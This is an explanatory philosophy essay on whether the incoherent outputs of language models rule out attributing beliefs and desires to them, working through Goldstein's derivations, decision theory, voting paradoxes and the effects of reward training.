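# Whether incoherent outputs from language models rule out attributing beliefs and desires to them

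## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people readily explain what chatbots do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. They might say that a chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, or that it wants to please the user. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations could be literally true. One argument that they can't be true starts from the fact that a model's outputs, taken together, are often incoherent.

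Suppose a user asks the same model, in three separate conversations, which of two tasks it would rather do. The model picks writing a poem over playing chess, playing chess over translating a letter, and translating the letter over writing the poem. No ranking of the three tasks fits all three answers. This makes it hard to say which task the model wants most, and one might conclude that it does not want any of them.

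Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The model's outputs are incoherent.
2. Nothing has beliefs and desires unless its outputs or actions reach some minimum of coherence.
3. So the model has neither beliefs nor desires.

Simon Goldstein develops this argument in most detail in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He holds that the incoherence follows from next-word prediction itself, so bigger models and more training data would not remove it. He is more cautious about concluding that language models lack beliefs. He thinks they may be too incoherent to have them, but theories of belief differ on how much coherence is required. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the closely related problem that small changes of wording can change a model's behaviour. They describe it as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these systems have beliefs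 and desires.

If the argument succeeds, talk of what a model believes or wants is at best a useful figure of speech. That would matter to people who test models for deception, for instance. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that deception by definition requires beliefs, so a speaker who believes nothing can say false things but cannot lie. The answer also bears on whether a model can be better or worse off. On one influential account, to harm someone is to frustrate their desires, so something without desires cannot be harmed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories would allow that "language agents" (programs built around a language model) have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein add that harm may require more than desires, perhaps consciousness.

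### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. In Goldstein's example, an imaginary model is given the text "long explanations of AI are" and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "dull" and 0.3 each to "fascinating" and "irrelevant". The network produces only these token probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to select a token. Greedy selection always outputs the most probable token, here "dull". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it outputs "dull" about 40% of the time. ChatGPT uses sampling, with some adjustments that exclude very improbable tokens.

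The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. In a conversation, the text includes everything the user and the model have written so far. This text is called the context, and the network processes it again before each new token.

This is why separate conversations share no memory. Training sets the strengths of the connections inside the network, and chatting with the model does not change them. A conversation adds text only to its own context. In the opening case, unless the surrounding software copied it there, the answer "poem" was not in the text from which the model computed its choice between chess and the letter, so the model had no way to fit its later answers to its earlier ones. A person who gave the same three answers over three days could have remembered the earlier ones.

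### Belief, desire and their numerical versions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, and people have hardly any of them in mind at a given moment. A desire is also an attitude to a state of affairs, but it isn't mistaken when the world fails to match it. If it is raining, someone who believes that it is sunny has made a mistake, while someone who merely wants it to be sunny has an unsatisfied desire.

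Beliefs and desires produce action together, so some philosophers define each in terms of the other. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. For example, someone who believes it will rain will look for an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help.

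Decision theory represents beliefs and desires with numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how strongly the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will come about. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 for someone in any weather, while going without has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If their credence in rain is 0.3, going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than 6, so they leave the umbrella at home. If their credence in rain is 0.5, going without has an expected utility of only 5, so they take the umbrella.

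An agent who fits this picture prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. No set of credences and utilities can therefore yield the three answers in the opening case. If the poem has a higher expected utility than chess, and chess has a higher one than the letter, then the letter cannot have a higher one than the poem.

Whether this matters for belief depends on what having a belief consists in, and there are three main views:

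- **Interpretationism** holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A woman who boards up her windows and stocks up on food believes that a hurricane may be coming, because that belief makes sense of what she is doing.
- **Representationalism** holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role, for example by being available for drawing conclusions and making plans.
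- **Dispositionalism** holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as a believer of it typically does, which includes being surprised if it turns out false.

Goldstein thinks that versions of all three require a fair amount of coherence. This is easiest to see for interpretationism, which requires the behaviour itself to make sense. A representationalist can at least ask whether coherent beliefs lie behind incoherent outputs.

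### Three kinds of coherence

"Coherence" here covers three demands that are worth keeping apart, since a system could meet one and fail another.

Logical consistency requires that a person's beliefs could all be true together. Someone who believes that the bakery is shut all day on Sundays and that it sells fresh bread on Sunday mornings has inconsistent beliefs.

A person's credences should also obey the axioms of probability. By one of these axioms, if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens equals the sum of their probabilities. A football fan who gives Red a 30 per cent chance of winning the league and Blue a 40 per cent chance should give "Red or Blue" a 70 per cent chance. If the fan says 30 per cent, the numbers do not cohere.

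Finally, preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. If they prefer juice to tea instead, their preferences are circular, like the model's answers in the opening case.

Philosophers show what is wrong with the last two failures by imagining someone who exploits them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable given the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The fan, for instance, would pay 30 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if Red wins, and 40 dollars for the same bet on Blue. He would also sell such a bet on "Red or Blue" for 30 dollars, so he would lose 40 dollars overall whoever wins the league.

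A money pump is a series of trades in which the agent accepts each trade but ends up with what it started with and less money. The drinker with circular preferences will pay a cent to swap tea for juice, another to swap juice for coffee and a third to swap coffee for tea, and can then start again.

The point holds even if the agent never meets such a bookmaker, because the fault is the conflict between the agent's attitudes, and the certain loss is a symptom of it.

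### A norm for believers or a condition for belief

Even if a model's outputs are incoherent in one of these ways, it may not follow that the model has no beliefs. That depends on whether coherence is a condition for having beliefs at all or only a norm that believers ought to meet and often miss. The three-step argument requires coherence to be a condition.

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, because the norm of coherence applies to her and she breaks it. A toaster is arational, because the norm does not apply to it. The person can break the norm only because she holds both beliefs. So if coherence is just a norm, the opening case could show at most that the model is irrational, which would make it a confused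 agent with conflicting desires. To conclude that the model has no desires, the argument has to show that it is arational, like the toaster.

Grammar is a rough comparison. A speaker who gets a verb wrong is still speaking English, though badly, while a string of random syllables isn't English at all. Anyone making the argument has to show that the outputs of language models are more like the random syllables.

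Normativists hold that belief is by nature subject to norms, but this does not support the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article contrasts two claims about someone who believes P and also believes that P implies Q. Nick Zangwill, a normativist, says it is essential to belief that this person *should* believe Q. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, say that the two beliefs typically *lead* the person to believe Q. Someone who never draws the conclusion is no counterexample to Zangwill's claim, but if enough of a system's states behaved like that, a functionalist would have reason to doubt that they were beliefs. Incoherent behaviour therefore counts against having beliefs only under a requirement of the functionalist's sort. Grace Helton takes an intermediate position, arguing that a believer must have the capacity to revise its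 beliefs rationally. A system could have that capacity and often fail to use it.

Hofweber and colleagues decide whether the norms apply by looking at the function of a model's states, not by counting contradictions. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. In a model trained only to predict text, the states function to predict text, so a false state that predicts well is not defective. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give such states a new function, and they can then become beliefs. On this test, consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have beliefs.

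Concluding that a model is arational would still leave some questions about its mind open. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang give a related argument, based on rationality, that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that models might still think arationally, by association alone.

### How much incoherence, and whose

Even if belief requires some coherence, it cannot require perfect coherence, because then nobody would have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder note that people show all the failures that critics hold against language models: contradictory choices under different wordings, actions at odds with stated beliefs, and probabilities that break the axioms. Whether we can attribute beliefs therefore depends on the degree of incoherence. A man may make circular choices among three drinks and be perfectly predictable about everything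 else. Attributing beliefs and desires to him is still the best way to understand him, but it would not be if none of his choices helped predict the next.

Goldstein expects the incoherence of models to be widespread, because a next-word predictor routinely spreads its probability over many possible continuations. The evidence so far is mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper in economics, cites findings that later generations of models depart less from rational choice than earlier ones and that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief per case predicted most of the answers well. These were narrow problems, each about one yes-or-no fact, so the result does not show that models are coherent in general,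 but it does mean that nobody can simply assume pervasive incoherence.

Contradictions are still easy to find, and they are harder to interpret in a model than in an animal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason. We know a dog's drives fairly well, so when we see it go for unattended food, we can work out what it believes. But a language model's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs. A model that only converses also takes no actions we could compare with its words, so when it asserts one thing and then the opposite, it is unclear which assertion should count as its belief.

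The argument also requires all the outputs to belong to one subject. If three different people had given the three answers in the opening case, nobody would call any of those people incoherent. With a language model, several things could be the believer. One is the trained network. But Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense is a mathematical function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and that it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Another candidate is the single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's thread of memory. A third is the character that the network plays, such as a helpful assistant or a villain in a story. The same character may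 appear in many conversations and be absent from others.

Goldstein's argument is about the network, and he allows that it might not apply to an agent confined to a single context. If each context has its own agent, the opening case involves three agents with one preference each. To run the money pump on any one of them, the user would have to offer all three trades in the same conversation, where the model's earlier choices are part of its input.

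## Why next-word prediction is said to make incoherent outputs unavoidable

A model might contradict itself only because it is a bad model. More training would then fix the problem, and the first step of the three-step argument would hold less well with each new release. To get a stronger result, Goldstein imagines a model whose token probabilities are as reasonable as possible and tries to show that the text it produces from them will still be incoherent.

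His derivations assume little about language models beyond a network that gives probabilities for the next word and a procedure that uses them to choose words. He considers the network's internal design irrelevant, along with the further training that turns it into a helpful chatbot. He also assumes that the user asks each question in a fresh conversation, where the model has no access to its earlier answers. Several research teams have tested language models as forecasters this way.

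### What the argument assumes about the model

Goldstein first assumes semantic coherence, which requires the token probabilities for logically related questions to fit one underlying view of the propositions asked about. Suppose one user asks "Will Red win the league?" and another asks "Will Red fail to win the league?" The probability of "yes" to the first question should equal the probability of "no" to the second. The model also cannot give "yes" a probability of 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for "A and B", because A and B cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone.

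Real models also give some probability to replies that are neither yes nor no, such as a remark that the question is strange. He sets these aside with a method from Hofweber and colleagues that compares the total probability of affirmative answers with the total for negative ones. Semantic coherence is then a constraint on the proportions of affirmative and negative answers.

Goldstein gives two reasons to think an ideal model would meet this demand. The first is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that a system that reasons by manipulating strings of symbols will get reliably from truths to other truths only if it respects what the strings mean. The second involves a known defect, the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues identified. A model that has learned from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to say who the first woman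 to travel to space was. GPT-4 had this problem much less than GPT-3, and it seems natural to say that an ideal model would not have it at all.

Training should also make a model's probabilities more coherent. People who accept that Red will win also tend to accept that Red or Blue will win, so a model will predict what people write better if its probabilities follow the same logic. Goldstein presents this as a testable tendency, not a proof.

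His other assumption, uncertainty, is that a model asked how likely something is, or which of two actions it would choose, spreads its probability over several answers. This also comes from training. People disagree about likelihoods and preferences, so a model that put all its probability on "30%" would predict badly whenever the text went on with "20%". He adds that training usually includes regularization, which penalizes extreme predictions. More data would not remove the uncertainty, because the answers in the text do vary.

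Critics can question both assumptions. But without assuming semantic coherence, the result still implies that an uncertain model will have semantically incoherent token probabilities or incoherent outputs.

### Inconsistent assertions

The simplest derivation concerns yes-or-no answers. It needs two propositions that cannot both be true, such as "Red will win the league" and "Blue will win the league". Goldstein's model gives each a probability of 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for all the other teams.

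| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Answer under greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Red win? | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Will Blue win? | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Will Red or Blue win? | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |

Nothing is wrong with these probabilities, but a model that uses greedy selection will output that Red won't win, that Blue won't win, and that one of them will. Although each is the more probable answer to its question, the three cannot all be true.

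Whether this is irrational depends on what a speaker needs in order to assert something. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. Nobody can know three things that cannot all be true, so a speaker who follows this rule will never assert all three. But the speaker will often have to keep quiet. With the probabilities above, they could not answer any of the three questions with a flat yes or no.

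Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) defend a much weaker standard in *Assertion is Weak*. They describe an office lottery with 2,000 tickets, of which Claire has 500 and 1,500 colleagues have one each. If someone asks who is going to win, "It'll be Claire" seems a good answer, even though her chance is one in four. They think speakers balance accuracy against informativeness. "Somebody will win" is certain to be true but tells the listener nothing useful, so a speaker may risk saying "Claire will win" instead. That speaker gives the most probable specific answer, as greedy selection does.

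*Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín 2022) shows how best guesses can conflict. Suppose James Bond's pursuers give a 40 per cent chance to his hiding in London and 20 per cent each to Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. It is natural to say that they think the city is London but the country is Germany, since the three German cities add up to 60 per cent.

Holguín argues that to think something is to guess at the answer to a particular question, so what a person thinks can change with the question, although a rational person's thoughts about any one question are consistent. He admits that it would sound strange to answer "London" and then immediately "Germany". Still, on this account the model's three answers about Red and Blue look like reasonable guesses at three different questions. Holguín defends this view of thinking but holds that assertion requires better evidence, whereas Mandelkern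 and Dorst extend the view to assertion.

Goldstein leaves the dispute open. If the weaker standard is right, inconsistent assertions do not show that the model is irrational, so he needs a kind of incoherence that is irrational even by that standard.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Asking a language model for a probability doesn't necessarily remove the inconsistency, because the number it states is also text. Given the question "How likely is Red to win?", the network computes one token probability for the answer "10%", another for "20%", and so on. Researchers who use language models as forecasters do ask for probabilities, with prompts that require a number between 0 and 1, and this avoids the yes-or-no format, which hides how uncertain the model is.

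In Goldstein's example, the model's uncertainty comes down to three hypotheses about the chances. Applied to the league, they look like this:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Red | Blue | Red or Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row satisfies the axioms of probability. For the question about Red, the answer "30%" has a token probability of 0.4 and the other two answers have 0.3 each, so greedy selection outputs "30%". For Blue it outputs "40%" for the same reason. For "Red or Blue", however, P2 and P3 both give 30%, so "30%" has a combined token probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "70%". The model therefore answers 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the same incoherent numbers as in the football fan example.

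A sensible person with the same uncertainty would not answer in this way. She would average the hypotheses according to their weights:

- Red: 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21 per cent
- Blue: 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 25 per cent
- Red or Blue: 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 30 = 46 per cent

Her answers are coherent, since 21 and 25 add up to 46. If every row adds up, a weighted average of the rows always does too. Greedy selection picks the most heavily weighted number in each column separately, so its picks can come from different rows and may not add up. In this example, the model could never answer "21%", because none of the three hypotheses contains that figure.

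Goldstein gives the conditions for this failure in a footnote. The most probable hypothesis must have a weight below 0.5. The other hypotheses must all disagree about two incompatible claims but agree on the probability that one or the other is true, and the most probable hypothesis must assign a different probability to that. The example in the table meets these conditions.

If the remaining hypotheses never agree, a different question can reveal the conflict. Suppose P3 put Blue at 15 per cent, making "Red or Blue" 35 per cent. A user could ask whether the chance of "Red or Blue" is either 30 or 35 per cent. The answer "yes" would have a token probability of 0.6, even though the model's separate answers for Red and Blue still add up to 70 per cent.

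If a single hypothesis has more than half the weight, greedy selection picks its answer to every question, and the answers are coherent. So when Goldstein says that incoherence is guaranteed, he means that a sufficiently uncertain model will answer some set of questions incoherently, though it may answer many other sets coherently.

Defenders of weak assertion can also accept this result. "Red is 30 per cent likely to win" is another claim about the world, and the model has again given its best guess at each of three questions.

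### From stated probabilities to bets

Goldstein therefore moves from what a model says to what it does. He takes a model's actions to consist of text, much as a player in a text-based game acts by typing a move. In his casino game, the prompt gives the model a budget of $1,000 and explains that it can buy or sell bets, each of which pays $100 if some proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The model should assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the last. It then has to name the price at which it would be indifferent between buying and selling the bet. For an agent with a credence of 0.21 in the proposition, that price is $21.

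Suppose the token probabilities for prices match the earlier ones for percentages, so that "30 dollars" has a probability of 0.4 for the bet on Red, and so on. The model will then make the same three trades as the football fan: it buys the bets on Red and Blue from the casino for 30 and 40 dollars and sells the bet on "Red or Blue" for 30. That leaves it 40 dollars down, and the season can end in three ways:

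| Champion | Balance after trading | Bet on Red | Bet on Blue | Bet on "Red or Blue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −40 | +100 | 0 | −100 | −40 |
| Blue | −40 | 0 | +100 | −100 | −40 |
| Another team | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

The bets on Red and Blue together pay what the model owes on "Red or Blue", so it has in effect bought something for 70 dollars and sold the same thing for 30. The casino can arrange this without any inside knowledge of football. The person who averaged the hypotheses would pay 46 dollars for the first two bets and receive 46 for the third, so she would break even.

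Goldstein argues that weak assertion is no defence here because it is not a theory of rational action. Holguín draws a similar distinction. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of 100 may think that she will lose, but she should not take this for granted when deciding whether to sell the ticket for a penny. In *Thinking and being sure*, Goodman and Holguín (2022) also hold that what we think and what we are sure of bear on action in quite different ways. It may be fine to state a best guess, but a gambler who sets prices by it ignores every other possibility.

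In the imaginary casino, only the rules of the game turn "30 dollars" into a commitment. The token probabilities are the same as before. Someone might object that naming a price there is therefore still only talk, but a price would become a commitment in the same way in a real market. If a developer connects the model to software that trades at whatever price the model writes, the answer costs real money.

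### Circular preferences

Bets test credences and utilities together. Goldstein's last derivation asks directly which of two actions the model would rather perform. Take the three tasks from the opening case: writing a poem, playing chess and translating a letter. Suppose the model's token probabilities reflect four possible rankings of them, with these weights:

| Ranking, best first | Weight | Poem or chess? | Chess or letter? | Letter or poem? |
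|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, chess, letter | 0.4 | Poem | Chess | Poem |
| Chess, letter, poem | 0.2 | Chess | Chess | Letter |
| Letter, poem, chess | 0.2 | Poem | Letter | Letter |
| Letter, chess, poem | 0.2 | Chess | Letter | Letter |

Each ranking is transitive. The token probability of "poem" in the first choice is the total weight of the rankings that put the poem above chess, which is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Chess also gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 against the letter. The letter gets 0.6 against the poem, because three rankings with a weight of 0.2 each put it higher. (Goldstein's text at one point gives the weights for the first choice as 0.8 and 0.2, but his table yields 0.6 and 0.4.) Under greedy selection, the model picks the poem over chess, chess over the letter, and the letter over the poem.

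If a language model's answers follow the same weights when each swap has a small price, the model will also pay for every swap, so a trader could run a money pump on it.

The circle is a case of the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. In a club of ten members, four could hold the first ranking and two could hold each of the others. Every member's ranking would be transitive, but six of the ten would prefer the poem to chess, six chess to the letter, and six the letter to the poem, so the majority's preferences would run in a circle. When a model chooses between two options by greedy selection, it is in effect counting votes, with weights in place of voters. The inconsistent answers about Red and Blue arise in a similar way, with the possible champions in place of the rankings.

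The comparison also shows a limit of the result, since majority preferences don't always form a cycle. Suppose the weights were 0.4 for poem–chess–letter, 0.3 for chess–poem–letter and 0.3 for chess–letter–poem. Chess beats the poem by 0.6 to 0.4, the poem beats the letter by 0.7 to 0.3, and chess beats the letter by 1 to 0. The model's choices would be transitive even though no ranking has a majority.

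Goldstein writes that a circle will appear somewhere once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. The example shows that the rankings also have to disagree in the right pattern. He later allows that incoherent choices may be less widespread than inconsistent assertions if the model's possible rankings largely agree.

*Revealed Rationality* cites findings that people can exploit real language models directly with both Dutch books and money pumps. These findings do not by themselves show that the models fail for the reason Goldstein gives, since a badly trained model could lose money in the same way.

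### What changes when the model samples

Chatbots usually sample their answers, and Goldstein thinks this makes the incoherence worse. A model that samples will sometimes say that Red will win and sometimes that Red won't, so it contradicts itself even on a single question. It can be incoherent even when one hypothesis or ranking has more than half the weight, because it will occasionally sample an answer that fits one of the others.

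Sampling makes incoherence possible on more questions than greedy selection does, but on any particular set of questions it can give incoherent answers less often. In Goldstein's examples, greedy selection gives incoherent answers every time. If the model instead draws each answer independently, the three answers about Red and Blue are inconsistent about 54 per cent of the time, the three stated probabilities fail to add up about 83 per cent of the time, and the three choices form a circle 28 per cent of the time.

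He slightly overstates the effect of sampling when he says that a model's preferences become intransitive as soon as it gives some probability to two different rankings. Suppose the two rankings are poem–chess–letter and poem–letter–chess. The model will choose the poem over both alternatives whichever ranking it draws from, so its three pairwise choices can never form a circle. A trader could still make money from it, because the model might pay to swap the letter for chess in one conversation and chess for the letter in another.

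### Choosing an action and predicting an answer

Goldstein traces all these failures to a mismatch between two tasks. The first is comparing actions by their expected value, and the second is predicting the text most likely to follow a question about which action you would choose. A next-word predictor does the second, and he argues that this cannot substitute for the first.

An agent who maximizes expected utility assigns each action a single number that doesn't depend on the alternative, so its preferences are transitive. A token's probability can change with the alternative. "Poem" has a probability of 0.6 when the alternative is chess and 0.4 when it is the letter. Since no single number goes with the poem, the model's choices can be circular.

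An agent could face the same uncertainty about the three tasks and still choose coherently. Suppose each ranking gives 2 points to the task at the top, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. The poem's weighted average is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1 point. Chess and the letter also average 1 point each. An agent who chose by these averages would be indifferent among the tasks and would refuse to pay for any of the swaps. As with the football forecasts, the answers stay coherent because the agent averages before answering.

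Probabilities and expected values also combine differently, a point Goldstein takes from the philosopher David Lewis. If two answers exclude each other, the probability that one or the other comes next is the sum of their probabilities. Expected values don't add up this way. A voucher that gives its holder either a drink worth 2 dollars or one worth 4 dollars, with equal chances, is worth 3 dollars, not 6. Goldstein concludes that we can't treat a model's token probabilities as measures of how good each option is.

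## Whether the proof covers the models now in use

Goldstein writes that a language model's forecasts are "guaranteed to be incoherent" and its preferences "guaranteed to be intransitive". His derivations use examples, which show only that certain token probabilities lead to incoherent outputs. To establish a guarantee, he would have to cover every set of token probabilities that a good model might have, or at least those that training produces.

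The derivation about yes-or-no answers comes closest to covering the models now in use, while preferences are less straightforward. Suppose a model has semantically coherent token probabilities and uses greedy selection. If it gives one team more than half the probability of winning the league, it answers yes to exactly those claims that would be true if that team won, so its answers are consistent. If no team has more than half, it answers no when asked whether any particular team will win, but yes when asked whether one of them will. In that case, a user who can ask about every team will always find a contradiction.

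### When choices form a circle

A circle requires rankings that disagree in a particular pattern, however many rankings there are. With three tasks, greedy selection cannot produce a circle if one of the tasks never comes last. If that task is chess, any ranking that puts the poem above chess must be poem–chess–letter. So if the poem beats chess, that ranking has more than half the weight, and greedy selection follows it in every choice. The same reasoning applies if the letter beats chess. If neither does, chess beats both of them, and an option that beats both others cannot be part of a circle. In Goldstein's example, each of the three tasks comes last in some ranking, so a circle is possible.

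The economist Duncan Black proved a general version for voters in the 1940s. He supposed that the options lie along a line, as political parties might from left to right, and that each voter has a favourite and likes the options on either side less the further they are from it. If every voter's ranking is "single-peaked" in this way, the majority's preferences among the options never form a circle, ties aside. Ten tasks arranged from shortest to longest allow 512 single-peaked rankings, and a model could give some probability to all of them without its greedy choices forming a circle.

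Even without such an arrangement, circles need fairly particular weights. Three tasks have six possible rankings, each with its own weight. By a standard result in voting theory, if someone picked the six weights at random, with every combination equally likely, greedy selection would give a circle in only one case in 16. Real models' weights are not random, so this isn't an estimate for them, and the chance of at least one circle grows with the number of options.

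If a model samples from two rankings of three tasks, its choices can form a circle only if the last task in one ranking is above that ranking's first task in the other. Poem–chess–letter and chess–poem–letter don't meet this condition because the letter comes last in both, so a model that draws from them varies only in whether it chooses the poem or chess.

Sampling also means that a model may produce circles only some of the time. The rate of 28 per cent in Goldstein's example is the sum of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 for his circle and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 for the opposite one. If each answer were a fair coin toss, the rate would be 25 per cent, so the model in the example is close to having no preferences at all. The rate falls as the answers become more lopsided. A model that follows one ranking with a probability of 0.9 on each pair produces a circle 9 per cent of the time, and at 0.99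 about 1 per cent. Chatbots sample their answers, so how often they produce circles depends largely on how lopsided training makes those answers.

### What training by reward changes

Goldstein sets aside the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. But the derivations depend on the token probabilities, which this training systematically changes.

The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and the training adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the original one. A number β sets how heavily it counts. The distribution that does best on reward minus penalty has a simple form:

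new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the optimum, nothing can be gained by moving a little probability from one answer to another. This means that the reward minus β times the logarithm of new over original probability has to be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the formula. For a choice between two answers, it becomes a sum:

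log of new odds = log of original odds + (difference in reward) / β

Suppose the reward for choosing a task is its utility, which is 2 for the poem, 1 for chess and 0 for the letter. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the original model chooses each task in any pair with probability 1/2.

| Choice | Difference in utility | Probability of the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or chess | 1 | 0.73 |
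| Chess or letter | 1 | 0.73 |
| Poem or letter | 2 | 0.88 |

Greedy selection picks the poem over chess, chess over the letter, and the poem over the letter. No other utilities would have made these choices circular either, because the differences in utility (poem minus chess, chess minus letter, and letter minus poem) always sum to zero and so can't all be positive. In Goldstein's example, the logarithm of the odds is about 0.41 at every step and the sum is 1.22 rather than zero, so no set of utilities could have produced his numbers in this way.

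A model with the probabilities in the table is still uncertain about every choice. If it samples, its choices will form a circle about 13 per cent of the time. Halving β reduces this to 3 per cent.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution. Goldstein mentions in a footnote that language models might be "Boltzmann rational", choosing each action with probability proportional to its exponentiated expected value, but he leaves the question open. The question deserves more attention, because such a model still fits his description of a next-word predictor. The probability of "poem" still changes with the alternative, from 0.73 to 0.88, but all the probabilities can be computed from a single number for each task.

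### How circles can come back

The formula still includes the original model's probabilities. Suppose these were Goldstein's, 0.6 at every step of the circle. Training with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1 would cut the letter's probability against the poem from 0.6 to 0.17, which breaks the circle under greedy selection. If the utilities were 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the letter would still beat the poem with a probability of 0.55, and the circle would survive. Circles therefore persist among options with similar rewards, or when the penalty for drifting from the original model is heavy. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the circle would survive only if β were about 5 or more.

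A habit of favouring whichever option comes first is one such leaning. If a user asks "poem or chess?", "chess or letter?" and "letter or poem?", the habit pushes the model towards circular choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. When the two portfolios were identical, six of the seven models whose internal scores they could read leaned towards the first. They found that presentation changed the strength of a preference more than its direction. They also found that it mattered only when a model was nearly indifferent, as the formula would lead one to expect.

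When they averaged over both orders of presentation, one simple utility function per model, expected return minus a penalty for risk, accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in those seven models' log-odds. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards a chosen risk attitude, and its choices closely matched the target. They trained it to imitate target odds, without a reward, and tested only a narrow kind of decision. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a next-word predictor cannot have one utility function across separate prompts.

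The formula doesn't ensure this, because the reward may not come from a single utility function. Developers score answers to each prompt separately, so "poem" could earn a high reward when the alternative is chess and a low one when it is the letter. If the scores followed the majority view among human raters whose rankings formed Condorcet's pattern, training would strengthen the circular preferences. The formula also describes the best possible result, and actual training may fall well short of it.

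### How uncertain trained models are

Goldstein gives reasonable grounds for expecting a model that learns to predict text to stay uncertain, but training it for reward pushes it towards certainty. Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and they earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. Its average reward is 0.96, and it could raise this to 1 by always giving the first answer. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, even a tiny difference in reward favours certainty. Maximizing expected reward creates this pressure, and the penalty only opposes it (*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

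The penalty prevents complete certainty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that at the optimum every option keeps some probability, provided the original model gave it some. But a probability can still be very close to 1. In the example just given, a β of 0.05 raises the first answer's probability from 0.6 to about 0.92, and a β of 0.01 raises it above 0.9999.

Measurements confirm that chatbots' outputs are much less varied than those of the text predictors they are built from. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. Training a text predictor to be an assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. In one series of models writing stories, training on example answers, which involves no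 reward, reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on preferences then reduced it to about 2.17. Models trained to reason at length had the lowest numbers.

These figures don't give the probabilities of particular choices. A model may be almost certain how to begin its sentence and split 0.6 to 0.4 on the word that names the task. Small amounts of variation also compound. Yang and colleagues measured an effective choice of 1.23 tokens per step for the reasoning models, which gives about a billion effective ways to write 100 tokens, and these could lead to different answers.

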